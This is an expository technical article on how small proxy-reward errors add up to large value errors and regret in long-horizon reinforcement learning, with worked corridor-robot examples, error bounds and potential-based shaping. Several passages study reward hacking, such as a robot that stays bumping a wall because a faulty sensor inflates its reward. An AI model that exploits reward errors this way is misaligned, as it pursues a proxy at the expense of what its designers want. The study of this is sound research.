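# How small reward errors become large value errors in long-horizon reinforcement learning

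## Rewards, values and planning horizons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by receiving a number, called the reward, after each action. Training pushes the agent towards behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time. Programs that play Go and chess learned this way, and the method is now a standard part of training large language models.

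Designers rarely manage to specify exactly the reward they have in mind. The reward the agent receives is usually an approximation, a little too high in some situations and a little too low in others. A small error hardly matters over a single step, but an agent that plans ahead adds up rewards, errors included, over hundreds or thousands of future steps. The total can be badly wrong, which can make a worse plan look like the best one. The agent may then seek out the situations where its reward is most inflated.

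### A robot in a corridor

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state and action, and transition probabilities, which specify how likely each next state is after the agent acts. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

For example, a robot moves along a corridor of three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from the left, with a charging point beyond cell 3. The states are the cells and the charging point. The actions are a step left and a step right. A step left from cell 1 hits the wall and leaves the robot in place. A step right from cell 3 puts the robot on the charging point, earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. Every other move earns 0. The robot never slips here, but a Markov decision process could also include a 10% chance of slipping.

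A policy, written π, is a rule that fixes which action the agent takes in each state, or with what probability it takes each one. The return is the total reward of a run, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts in cell 1 and always steps right collects rewards of 0, 0 and 1, so its return is 0.9² = 0.81.

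Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for discounting future rewards. It keeps their sum finite when a run never ends, and it favours reaching the goal sooner. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the run stops at the next step. A run then lasts about ten steps on average with γ = 0.9, and about a hundred with γ = 0.99. This average length, 1/(1−γ), is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count. Its duration in seconds depends on the length of a step. In Murphy's example, a controller acts every tenth of a second, so γ = 0.95 gives an effective horizon of two seconds.

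The value function V^π(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows π. V*(s) is the same thing under the best policy. The Q-function Q*(s, a) is finer: it is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting in the best way afterwards. What makes these quantities tractable is the Bellman equation, which ties the value of each state to the values of its neighbours:

V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × expected V*(next state) ]

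For the robot at γ = 0.9, cell 3 has value 1, cell 2 has value 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and cell 1 has value 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The equation for a fixed policy is the same, except that it uses the policy's action instead of the maximum. An agent that has Q* needs no further planning, because it can take the action with the highest Q* value in each state. Such a policy is called greedy.

| Cell and action | Q* at γ = 0 | Q* at γ = 0.9 | Q* at γ = 1 |
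|---|---|---|---|
| 1, left | 0 | 0.729 | 1 |
| 1, right | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 2, left | 0 | 0.729 | 1 |
| 2, right | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3, left | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 3, right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At γ = 0, the charger affects the robot's Q-values only in cell 3. At γ = 1, every entry is 1 because a robot that moves away can always come back later, so the Q-function doesn't favour reaching the charger sooner. Murphy works through a similar corridor with the same pattern and concludes that γ, like the reward, is a design choice that has to reflect the desired behaviour.

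Occupancy is the share of discounted time that a policy spends in each state and action. For the robot that walks right from cell 1 at γ = 0.9, the shares are 0.1 for cell 1, 0.09 for cell 2 and 0.081 for cell 3, and the remaining 0.729 falls after the run ends. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the fact that a policy's return, multiplied by 1 − γ, equals its average reward weighted by occupancy. The robot earns a reward of 1 in cell 3 and nothing elsewhere, so its weighted average is 0.081 × 1 = 0.081, which equals 0.1 times its return of 0.81. A policy's return therefore depends on the reward only at the states and actions that the policy visits.

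The second is average reward, an alternative to discounting for tasks that never end. Suppose someone carries the robot from the charger back to cell 1, which takes one step, and the walk starts again. The robot then earns 1 every four steps, or 0.25 per step on average. Discounted value and average reward are closely related when γ is near 1. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) gives a lemma that bounds the gap between the discounted value and the average reward multiplied by the effective horizon. For the looping robot at γ = 0.99, these are 24.87 and 25. In the average-reward setting, the natural measure of value is relative value, the expected sum of future rewards after subtracting the average from each. It is −1/8 for cell 1 and 3/8 for cell 3. The value is half a unit higher for cell 3 because a robot there is two steps closer to its next reward.

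### Computed and learned values

There are two ways to get hold of a value function, and they go wrong differently.

If the designer knows the transition probabilities and the reward, the agent can compute the values by solving the Bellman equation. One method, value iteration, starts from a guess and repeatedly updates it by putting the current guess into the right-hand side of the equation. If the guess starts at zero everywhere in the three-cell corridor, the first sweep gives cell 3 its value of 1, the second gives cell 2 its value of 0.9, and the third gives cell 1 its value of 0.81. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so enough sweeps bring the values as close to the exact solution as needed. That solution is exact only for the reward the designer supplied, so more sweeps do not correct an error in the reward.

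Exact computation also becomes hopeless when there are very many states, and often nobody knows the transition probabilities anyway. The agent must then learn the values from experience. It can follow a policy many times and average the returns, which Murphy notes is a noisy way to do it. Or it can update after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(next state) − V(s) ]

Here α is a learning rate. This is temporal-difference learning, and it relies on bootstrapping, which means that the target r + γV(next state) itself contains an estimate. If the robot starts with all estimates at zero, uses α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and walks from cell 1 to the charger three times, its estimates for cells 1, 2 and 3 are about 0.10, 0.45 and 0.88. The true values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The reward was correct throughout, but the estimates are least accurate far from the charger because information about the reward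 moves back only one cell per walk.

A learned value function can be wrong even when the reward is correct. If an agent plans with a learned model of its environment, the model is another source of error. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) splits the resulting value error into one part from wrong rewards and another from wrongly predicted states.

### Where a proxy reward comes from

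The true reward, r, expresses what the designer wants. The proxy reward, r̂, is the imperfect version that the agent actually receives or learns.

Some proxies are written by hand. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose reward has to combine arrival time, passenger comfort and compliance with traffic law. These are hard to measure and even harder to weigh against one another. In a traffic simulator they study, a designer might reward average vehicle speed when the real aim is short commutes. This is reasonable because the two are correlated under ordinary human driving.

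Designers also add rewards to speed up learning. A robot that receives no reward until it reaches a distant charger may take a very long time to find it by accident, so designers may reward progress along the way. Murphy warns that a football-playing agent rewarded for touching the ball may learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. Potential-based shaping is a safe way to add rewards because it provably leaves the best policies unchanged. It adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to the reward, where Φ is some function of the state.

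Other proxies are fitted to data about people. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) lists the main kinds of data as people's preferences between pairs of trajectories (recorded stretches of behaviour), demonstrations by experts, or both. Fitting a reward to demonstrations also depends on the horizon, because the algorithm must assume a discount factor to interpret them. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a bound on the error in the fitted reward that gets looser as the assumed discount factor rises.

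In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) identify a fault, which they call conflation of reward and value, that is common to hand-written and fitted proxies. The proxy rewards a state because of what it leads to, as if people wanted the state for itself. In the corridor, that would mean giving the agent a reward for every step it spends in cell 3.

### Reward error, value error and regret

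A small error in an agent's reward can lead to a larger error in its plans. The relationship between the two involves three separate quantities.

- The reward error is δ(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − r(s, a), and ε is its largest absolute size over all states and actions.
- The value error, η, is the largest absolute difference between an estimated value function and the true one.
- The regret is the true value lost by following the chosen policy instead of the best one. Both policies count at the true reward r, whatever reward the agent was using.

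(Elsewhere in the field "regret" often means the reward lost during the whole course of learning. Here it concerns one fixed policy.)

Now suppose the robot has a faulty charging sensor, which registers 0.12 every time the robot bumps the left wall. The proxy is correct everywhere else, so ε = 0.12. At γ = 0.9, bumping the wall forever has a proxy value of 0.12/(1 − 0.9) = 1.2, which is more than the 0.81 for walking to the charger, so a robot in cell 1 stays there. A robot in cell 2 turns back, because going back has a proxy value of 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 and going on has only 0.9. Only a robot in cell 3 still charges. The value error in cell 1 is 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. The regret is 0.81 in cell 1 and 0.9 in cell 2, which is all the true value available from those cells.

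Large errors can also produce no regret. If the proxy gives 100 for reaching the charger instead of 1, then ε and η are both 99, but the regret is zero because the robot walks to the charger exactly as before. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues point out that multiplying a reward by a positive constant can move it arbitrarily far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. They also note that scaling a reward down can bring it as close as one likes to its own negative, even though the two rank every pair of policies in opposite order. We can therefore learn very little from ε without knowing the scale of the rewards.

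A robot can also have a large value error and zero regret. After its three learning walks, the first robot had a reward error of zero and a value error of about 0.71, in cell 1. Yet if it knows where each step leads and picks the neighbouring cell with the higher estimated value, it moves right in every cell. Its regret is zero because its choices depend only on the order of the estimates, which was correct even though the estimates were far too low.

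Low regret doesn't guarantee that a policy completes the task. Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, point out that with a small enough discount factor, a policy that never reaches the goal may lose hardly any discounted value. If the corridor is extended to fifty cells and γ stays at 0.9, the charger is worth about 0.006 from the far end. A robot that never sets off therefore has a regret of about 0.006, even though its battery runs out.

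### The question

Suppose the proxy reward is wrong by at most ε at every state and action. How wrong can the values be? How bad can the resulting behaviour be under the true reward? What determines whether the worst case occurs?

The first two questions have known worst-case answers, which the next sections derive. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) states the standard result that a reward error of at most ε changes Q* by at most ε/(1−γ). Singh and Yee prove that small value errors cannot make a greedy policy arbitrarily bad. These bounds are finite, but over a long horizon they can be too large to be useful.

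I think the third question is more useful in practice, and the corridor hints at why. A robot that always walks right never touches the faulty sensor, so the proxy gives its return exactly. But a robot that stands at the wall collects the error at every step, so the proxy overstates its return by the full 1.2, even though ε and γ are the same in both cases.

That robot is a small example of reward hacking, which is getting a high proxy reward through behaviour the designer does not want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) gave the first formal definition and showed how hard reward hacking is to rule out. If the agent may choose among all randomised policies, for almost any proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward, some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. This result does not determine how much true value the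 agent loses, which depends on ε, γ and occupancy.

The assumption that a single ε bounds the reward error in every state is optimistic. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy is wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states, often ones that ordinary behaviour seldom reaches. A designer who has checked the reward only against ordinary behaviour has no guarantee that the ε found there also holds in the states an optimised policy will visit.

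## How per-step reward errors add up in a value function

Suppose for now that a single ε does hold in every state, and that the policy and the transition probabilities stay the same. Swapping the true reward for the proxy then changes nothing about where the agent goes, only what it collects on the way. If V̂^π is the value of policy π under the proxy and δₜ is the reward error at step t, then

V̂^π(s) − V^π(s) = expected value of [ δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … ]

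So the value error of a fixed policy is itself a value function, with δ in place of the reward.

The link between return and occupancy holds for any function of state and action, as Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues show in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms*. For δ it gives

V̂^π(s) − V^π(s) = 1/(1−γ) × (average of δ, weighted by occupancy)

If the robot whose sensor registers 0.12 whenever it bumps the left wall starts in cell 3 and always steps left, its first two moves carry no error and every later move carries an error of 0.12. With γ = 0.9, the discounted sum of these errors is 0.9² × 0.12 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.972. Multiplying the average error by the effective horizon gives the same result. The robot spends 0.81 of its discounted time bumping the wall, so the average error is 0.81 × 0.12 = 0.0972, and the effective horizon is 10.

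### The worst case

Occupancy shares add up to 1, so the weighted average of δ is at most ε in absolute value. The value error of any fixed policy is therefore at most ε/(1−γ). It reaches this limit only if every step the policy takes has a reward error of size ε with the same sign.

The optimal Q-function needs a separate argument, because the best policy under the proxy may differ from the best policy under the true reward. Xu proves the bound from the Bellman equation. Write Q̂* for the optimal Q-function under the proxy and subtract the two Bellman equations:

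Q̂*(s, a) − Q*(s, a) = δ(s, a) + γ × expected value of [ max Q̂*(next state) − max Q*(next state) ]

Let D be the largest absolute difference between Q̂* and Q* anywhere. If no entry in one list of numbers differs by more than D from the matching entry in another list, then the maximums of the two lists differ by at most D as well. The bracket is therefore no larger than D, and the right-hand side is no larger than ε + γD. This holds at every state and action, including the one where the difference is largest, so

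D ≤ ε + γD, and hence D ≤ ε/(1−γ).

The fixed-policy formula also gives a finer result for the optimal values. The policy that is best under the proxy has at least as high a proxy value as the truly best policy, and the truly best policy has at least as high a true value as the proxy's favourite. Combining the two inequalities gives

error collected by the truly best policy ≤ V̂*(s) − V*(s) ≤ error collected by the proxy's best policy

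For the robot with the faulty sensor in cell 1, the best policy under the true reward collects no error, the best policy under the proxy collects 1.2, and the optimal value is off by 0.39. The error in the optimal value thus depends on which policies collect the reward error, and an agent that compares many plans under the proxy tends to pick one that collects a lot of it.

The table gives the worst case for a reward error of 0.01, next to the true value of two simple reward streams.

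| γ | Effective horizon | Largest value error at ε = 0.01 | True value of earning 1 at every step | True value of earning 1 once, at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 |

A designer can also use the bound to calculate how accurate the reward must be to keep value errors within a chosen limit. For every value to be correct to within 0.1, the reward error can be at most 0.01 at γ = 0.9, but only 0.0001 at γ = 0.999.

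### Absolute and relative error

It isn't clear that this should be called amplification. When the true reward is 1 at every step, the true value and the largest error grow with the horizon at the same rate, so the error stays at 1% of the value in every row of the table. More generally, if the true reward is always at least some positive number c, the value error is at most ε/c times the true value for any γ.

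Multiplying every return by 1−γ removes the horizon factor, so a reward error of at most ε changes any policy's objective by at most ε. The 2021 paper *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* uses this scaling from the start. The same bound holds for average reward in tasks that never end.

With sparse rewards the picture is different. Suppose that a path takes 100 steps to reach a goal, that the next step earns a reward of 1 and ends the run, and that the true reward everywhere else is zero. The proxy pays 0.02 too much on each of the 100 steps before the goal. At γ = 0.99:

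- The true value at the start is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.
- The value error is 0.02 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)/(1 − 0.99), or about 1.27.

A reward error of 2% of the only real reward has become a value error about three and a half times the true value. The proxy puts the start at 1.63, although no policy can truly earn more than 1. (The general bound for ε = 0.02 is 2, and the path accumulates 63% of that before it ends.)

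Rescaling to an average per step doesn't help here. The goal is then worth about 0.0037 and the error about 0.0127, in the same proportion as before. The error no longer grows with the horizon, but rescaling has also shrunk the value of the goal.

A smaller discount factor does not necessarily help either, if the error is measured relative to the true value. At γ = 0.9 the value error on the same path falls to 0.2, but the true value of the distant goal falls to about 0.00003, so the error is more than 7,000 times the true value. At γ = 0.999 the error rises to 1.90 and the true value to 0.90, a ratio of about 2. Lowering the discount factor reduces the total error by giving later steps less weight, but it reduces the value of a distant reward much faster.

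The value error becomes large because the true reward is sparse while the proxy's errors occur at every step. If the proxy were exact on the first 100 steps and gave 1.02 instead of 1 at the goal, the value error would be 0.02 × 0.37, or about 0.007, which is still 2% of the true value. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) derives a bound for a system of this kind, which simulates some number of steps ahead and then scores the outcome once. The scoring error enters the bound once, however long the simulation runs, but the error in simulating each step is multiplied by the number of steps, until the product reaches the full range of possible scores.

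Even with dense rewards, a constant relative error in value can make an agent choose the wrong plan, because the agent compares plans by the difference in their values. Suppose two plans earn 1 at every step, and one also earns an extra 1 at the start. At γ = 0.999 their values are 1,000 and 1,001, so a 1% error in either value is ten times the difference between them. If the better plan earned 1.03 at every step, it would be ahead by 30, and reward errors of up to 0.01 could not reverse the order. A long horizon therefore does the most harm when the plans differ in a few isolated rewards and the errors recur at every step.

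### Errors that cancel

The worst case assumes that all the errors have the same sign. If the proxy reward on the 100-step path alternates between 0.02 too high and 0.02 too low from one step to the next, neighbouring errors almost cancel. The value error drops from 1.27 to about 0.006, with ε and γ unchanged.

Random errors fall between these cases. Suppose the path runs through 100 different states, and the error in each is +0.02 or −0.02 with equal probability, independently of the others. The variances of independent errors add, so the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of the number of steps. Without discounting, the typical sum would be 0.02 × √100 = 0.2, compared with 2 if all the errors had the same sign. With γ = 0.99, it is about 0.13.

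This holds only if the path is chosen without regard to the errors and keeps reaching new states. If the reward function is 0.02 too high in some state, the same error recurs on every visit, so the total error grows in proportion to the time an agent stays there, even if the original error was random.

Noise that takes a fresh value on each visit does less harm. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn from simulated runs, with one learned model for the transitions and another for the rewards. Part of the analysis covers REINFORCE, a training method that estimates from sampled runs how a small change in the policy would change its return. Fresh noise with a mean of zero leaves this estimate correct on average, and the variance it adds shrinks as the number of runs grows.

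A systematic reward error can shift the estimate, and more runs don't remove the shift. Timor and colleagues show that the size of the shift depends on how the accumulated error changes with the policy. If every policy accumulates the same error from a given starting state, the shift is zero. This can happen even when the individual errors are very large, and potential-based shaping is the standard way to achieve it.

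### Potential-based shaping

The shaping term γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) is a discounted difference in the potential Φ. Treated as a reward error, it has the following discounted sum along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. If Φ is bounded and the run never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero and the sum is −Φ(s₀). *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that runs that end need an extra condition, usually that Φ is zero at every terminal state. Every policy then accumulates the same total error from a given start, whatever path it takes.

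Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding such a term leaves the set of best policies unchanged. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on their paper, gives a proof in a few lines. Begin with the Bellman equation for the original reward:

Q*(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right:

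Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = expected value of [ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max ( Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, and Q* − Φ solves it. This solution is unique when γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, so the optimal Q-function under the shaped reward is Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Subtracting Φ(s) changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Klassen notes that the same shift applies to the values of every policy, so shaping also preserves near-optimal policies.

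The converse also holds. If adding a term that depends on the transition preserves the best policies for every environment and original reward, the term must have this form (apart from rescaling the reward).

In the three-cell corridor, cells 1, 2 and 3 have potentials of 0, 5 and 10, the charger has a potential of 0, and γ = 0.9. The potentials add 4.5 to the reward for moving from cell 1 to cell 2, add 4 for moving from cell 2 to cell 3, and subtract 10 for moving onto the charger. The discounted sum of these changes from cell 1 is 4.5 + 3.6 − 8.1 = 0, which equals −Φ for that cell. The largest reward error is 10, ten times the only true reward, so the general bound allows a value error of up to 100. The largest actual value error is 10, in cell 3, and the regret is zero.

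The cancellation is exact, but a small mistake can break it. Suppose the designer leaves out the γ and adds Φ(next state) − Φ(state). This changes each reward by at most 1, but a robot in cell 2 can now step right for +5, step left for −5, and repeat this forever. Each loss comes one step after a gain, so discounting shrinks it more, and the loop has a proxy value of 5/1.9, or about 2.6. Walking to the charger has a proxy value of 5 + 0.9 × (1 − 10) = −3.1, so the robot goes back and forth and never charges. With the γ restored, the loop has a value of −5 and the walk −4.1, so the robot charges.

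The failure is easier to see with a bonus that rewards moves towards the goal but doesn't penalise moves away from it. In Klassen's example, a bicycle gets a reward of −1 for each move and 100 for reaching the goal, with no discounting. Adding a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal makes a move forward worth 2 and a move back worth −1. The pair totals 1, so the bicycle can collect more than 100 by repeating it. Subtracting 3 for each move back turns the bonus into a potential difference, and the pair then totals −2, the same as without the bonus.

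Potentials can also change during training. Bahrpeyma reports a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko that the terms still cancel if each state's potential is the same when the agent arrives as when it leaves. Many algorithms store past transitions and train on them again later. If such an algorithm updates the potential at one end of a stored transition but keeps the old one at the other, the terms no longer cancel.

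In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner that receives the shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with its Q-values set to Φ. This result also explains why this kind of reward error is harmless, since shaping amounts to a different first guess, which experience then corrects. Bahrpeyma cautions that the result covers learners that store a separate value for each state and action, and should not be assumed for neural networks.

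The next table shows how different errors change the value at the start of the 100-step path, with γ = 0.99 and a true value of 0.37.

| Reward error | ε | Value error at the start |
|---|---|---|
| +0.02 on every step before the goal | 0.02 | 1.27 |
| +0.02 or −0.02 at random on those steps | 0.02 | typically 0.13, either way |
| +0.02 and −0.02 by turns on those steps | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| +0.02 on the final reward only | 0.02 | 0.007 |
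| +0.02 on every step before the goal, then −3.46 on the final reward | 3.46 | 0 |

The last row is a case of potential-based shaping in which Φ is zero at the start. It has by far the largest ε but no value error at the start, because the negative reward error at the final step cancels all the excess reward from the earlier steps.

The proxy's error in the difference between any two policies' values equals the difference between the reward errors the policies accumulate. A small error that one policy collects at every step and the other avoids can therefore do more harm than a large one that both collect equally, so the harm doesn't depend only on the size of δ.

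### Errors in the transition model

So far we have assumed that the transition probabilities are correct. The simulation lemma is the standard result for a learned model that gets both the rewards and the transition probabilities wrong. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, to work out how accurate a model must be before an agent can rely on it for planning. In their proof, reward errors add up along a path, so T steps contribute at most T times the error of one step. Errors in the transition probabilities multiply along the path, because the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

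Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the usual modern form. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let τ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states in any one step. Then for any fixed policy,

value error ≤ ε/(1−γ) + γτ/(1−γ)²

The effective horizon enters squared in the part that comes from transitions. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, states an exact identity that explains the square. Suppose that the reward is correct and only the transitions are wrong. The value error is then the same as if the transitions were correct and the reward had an error of

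γ × (expected next value under the model's transitions − expected next value under the true ones)

at each state and action, where both expectations use the model's own value function. These equivalent reward errors accumulate over the horizon like any others, which accounts for one factor of 1/(1−γ). The other comes from their size. Sending the agent to the wrong state can cost all the reward it would have earned from there on, and with a reward of up to 1 at every step that is as much as 1/(1−γ).

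For a model that misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, the bounds are as follows.

| γ | Bound for ε = 0.01, correct transitions | Original lemma for τ = 0.01, correct rewards | Tight bound for τ = 0.01, correct rewards | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 99 | 49.7 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 10 | 9,990 | 909 | 1,000 |

At γ = 0.999 the original lemma permits an error ten times larger than any possible value, so it gives no information. Lobel and Parr trace this to double counting: the usual proof lets the model misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, even after the misplaced total has passed 100%. They track how much of the two distributions still overlaps and obtain a bound that levels off below the largest possible value:

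value error ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε)/(1−γ(1−τ))

A two-state example attains the bound. Each state leads only to itself, and one earns a reward of 1 per step while the other earns nothing. The model wrongly gives the rewarding state a probability τ of moving to the other, which has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1−τ). When the model's transitions are correct, τ is zero and the bound reduces to the simple bound ε/(1−γ), which is therefore already as tight as possible for reward errors alone.

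These are worst cases, and Timor and colleagues measured how far typical cases fall below them. They derived a related bound for deterministic environments whose transitions and rewards vary smoothly, and it held in all 525 configurations they tested. The bound was about 65 times the actual error in the median case, but in a few configurations the actual error came within 0.1% of it.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes from the simulation lemma that reward error is "not severe" next to transition error. That is a fair reading of the bound when rewards are dense, but not when they are sparse. If a run can earn only a single reward of 1, being in the wrong state can never change the return by more than 1, so the transition error term loses its second factor of the horizon. Suppose the model wrongly expects a 1% chance of a dead end at each step of the 100-step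 path. It then values the start at about 0.13 instead of 0.37, an error of 0.23, whereas the reward error of 0.02 per step produced an error of 1.27 on the same path. A wrong reward can also raise a value above the maximum return possible under the true reward, which wrong transitions cannot do.

Reward errors and transition errors also respond differently to more data. In a synthetic control task, Timor and colleagues found that ten times as much data cut the error of the learned reward by a factor of about nine, but cut the error of the learned transitions by only about a fifth. However, they trained the reward model on samples of the true reward. If the samples come from a proxy, more data brings the learned reward closer to the proxy but doesn't reduce the difference between the proxy and the true reward. A robot that expects to reach cell 2 and ends up in cell 1 can correct its transition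 model, but nothing it observes in the corridor shows that the 0.12 reward for bumping the wall is a mistake.

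## When a wrong value changes what the agent does

The faulty wall sensor does harm only because its error of 0.12 is large enough to make standing at the wall look better than walking to the charger. An error of 0.05 would have raised the Q-value of bumping the wall in cell 1 from 0.729 to 0.779, still below the 0.81 for a step right, so the robot would have charged as before. A value error does harm only if it changes a choice, and the harm depends on how much worse the new choice is.

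### The cost of optimising the proxy

Let π* be the truly best policy and π̂ the best policy under the proxy. Regret is the difference between their true values. Adding and subtracting each policy's proxy value splits it into three parts:

- V^π\*(s) − V̂^π\*(s), the amount by which the proxy underrates the truly best policy
- V̂^π\*(s) − V̂^π̂(s), the lead of the truly best policy over π̂ in proxy value
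- V̂^π̂(s) − V^π̂(s), the amount by which the proxy overrates π̂

The underrating and the overrating are value errors of fixed policies, so each is at most ε/(1−γ). The lead in proxy value is never positive, because no policy has a higher proxy value than π̂. Therefore

regret ≤ 2ε/(1−γ).

Lobel and Parr use the same decomposition for models whose transitions are also wrong. *Model approximation* (2024), a set of lecture notes, traces bounds of this kind to a 1997 paper by Müller. For the robot in cell 1 with the 0.12 sensor fault, the three parts are 0, −0.39 and 1.2, which add up to the regret of 0.81, below the bound of 2.4.

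A small example reaches the bound. Take one state with two actions, both of which lead back to it. The true rewards are 0 and 2ε, and the proxy reward is ε for both. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, always taking the better action has a true value of 0.02 × 100 = 2, and always taking the other has a true value of 0. Under the proxy, both have a value of 1. An agent that breaks the tie the wrong way loses 2, the most it could have earned. The loss can be almost as large without a tie. If the better action has a true reward of 0.0198 and a proxy reward of 0.0098, the worthless action has the higher proxy reward, and an agent that chooses it loses 1.98.

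The regret is at most 2ε per step when averaged over the horizon, so with dense rewards it stays in proportion to the value, as the value error does. If a run can earn only a single reward of 1, the regret can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound is informative only when ε is below (1−γ)/2, which is 0.005 at γ = 0.99 and 0.0005 at γ = 0.999.

The proof also covers an agent that hasn't fully optimised the proxy. If its policy's proxy value is x below the best possible, the policy that is best under the true reward can score at most x higher than the agent's policy under the proxy, so the regret is at most 2ε/(1−γ) + x.

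### Acting on approximate values

Singh and Yee start from the value error instead. Their agent knows the true reward and the transition probabilities, but its estimate of V* is wrong by up to η. It acts greedily, choosing the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted estimated value. They prove that

regret ≤ 2γη/(1−γ).

The proof starts with the state where the regret, L, is largest. Suppose the best action there is a, but the agent takes b because its estimates rate b at least as highly. The agent's estimate of the value that follows each action is off by at most η, and this error is discounted by γ. If the agent acted perfectly afterward, taking b instead of a would therefore reduce the expected return by at most 2γη. Its later mistakes can reduce the return by at most another γL. Hence L ≤ 2γη + γL, which rearranges to L ≤ 2γη/(1 − γ).

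If an agent chooses actions by looking one step ahead, using state values that are wrong by up to η and rewards that are wrong by up to ε, each choice can lose up to 2γη + 2ε in value, and the total discounted loss is at most (2γη + 2ε)/(1−γ). If the agent instead takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value, and each Q-value is wrong by up to η, the total loss is at most 2η/(1−γ).

The theorem's bound is tight for arbitrary estimates, although *Upper bounds on policy loss*, from the same lecture notes, gives a shorter proof and suggests that the bound is probably loose. Suppose a robot can wait in a room, with a reward of −0.18 per step, or leave, with a reward of 0, for a second room where it stays and every reward is 0. Both rooms have a true value of 0. Let γ = 0.9, and let the estimates be 0.1 for the first room and −0.1 for the second. The estimated value of waiting is then −0.18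 + 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.09, and that of leaving is 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.09. Because the two are tied, a greedy robot may wait forever and lose 0.18/(1−0.9) = 1.8, which is exactly the theorem's bound for η = 0.1.

Calculating η requires knowing V*, so Singh and Yee also give a version of their bound that replaces η with something measurable, the largest change that one more sweep of value iteration would make, divided by 1−γ. This works only if the sweeps use the true reward, because sweeps with the proxy reward measure the distance to the proxy's values.

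### Two bounds for the same mistake

An agent that solves the proxy exactly has a value error of at most ε/(1−γ). Inserting this for η in Singh and Yee's bound with wrong rewards gives

[2γε/(1−γ) + 2ε]/(1−γ) = 2ε/(1−γ)²

For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this is 200, while the direct argument gives 2. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy has a value above 100.

The extra factor comes from counting the same reward errors many times. The value error at any step already includes the reward errors of all later steps. Singh and Yee allow a new value error at every step, so they count a reward error t steps ahead once for its own step and once for each of the t steps before it. The total is ε(1 + 2γ + 3γ² + …) = ε/(1−γ)². In the direct argument, which compares whole policies, each reward error counts once per policy.

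The direct argument applies only to values that solve the proxy's Bellman equation exactly, which limits how much they can vary from one state to the next. In the two-room example, the estimates for neighbouring rooms differ by 0.2, and no reward accounts for the difference. A proxy whose exact values matched these estimates would need a reward error of 0.19 on one of the two moves in the first room. Estimates from unfinished learning do not solve the proxy's Bellman equation exactly, so the larger bound applies to them.

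*Model approximation* also considers a hybrid agent, which takes its values from the proxy but chooses actions with the true model, and suggests that in principle it should do better than the proxy's own policy. Potential-based shaping provides a counterexample. With potentials of 0, 5 and 10 in the three-cell corridor and γ = 0.9, the shaped values of the cells are 0.81, −4.1 and −9. A robot that uses these values with the shaped reward has no regret. If it uses them with the true reward, it values a step right from cell 1 at 0.9 × (−4.1) = −3.7 and bumping the wall at 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73, so it stays at the wall and earns nothing.

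### Continuous values and jumping policies

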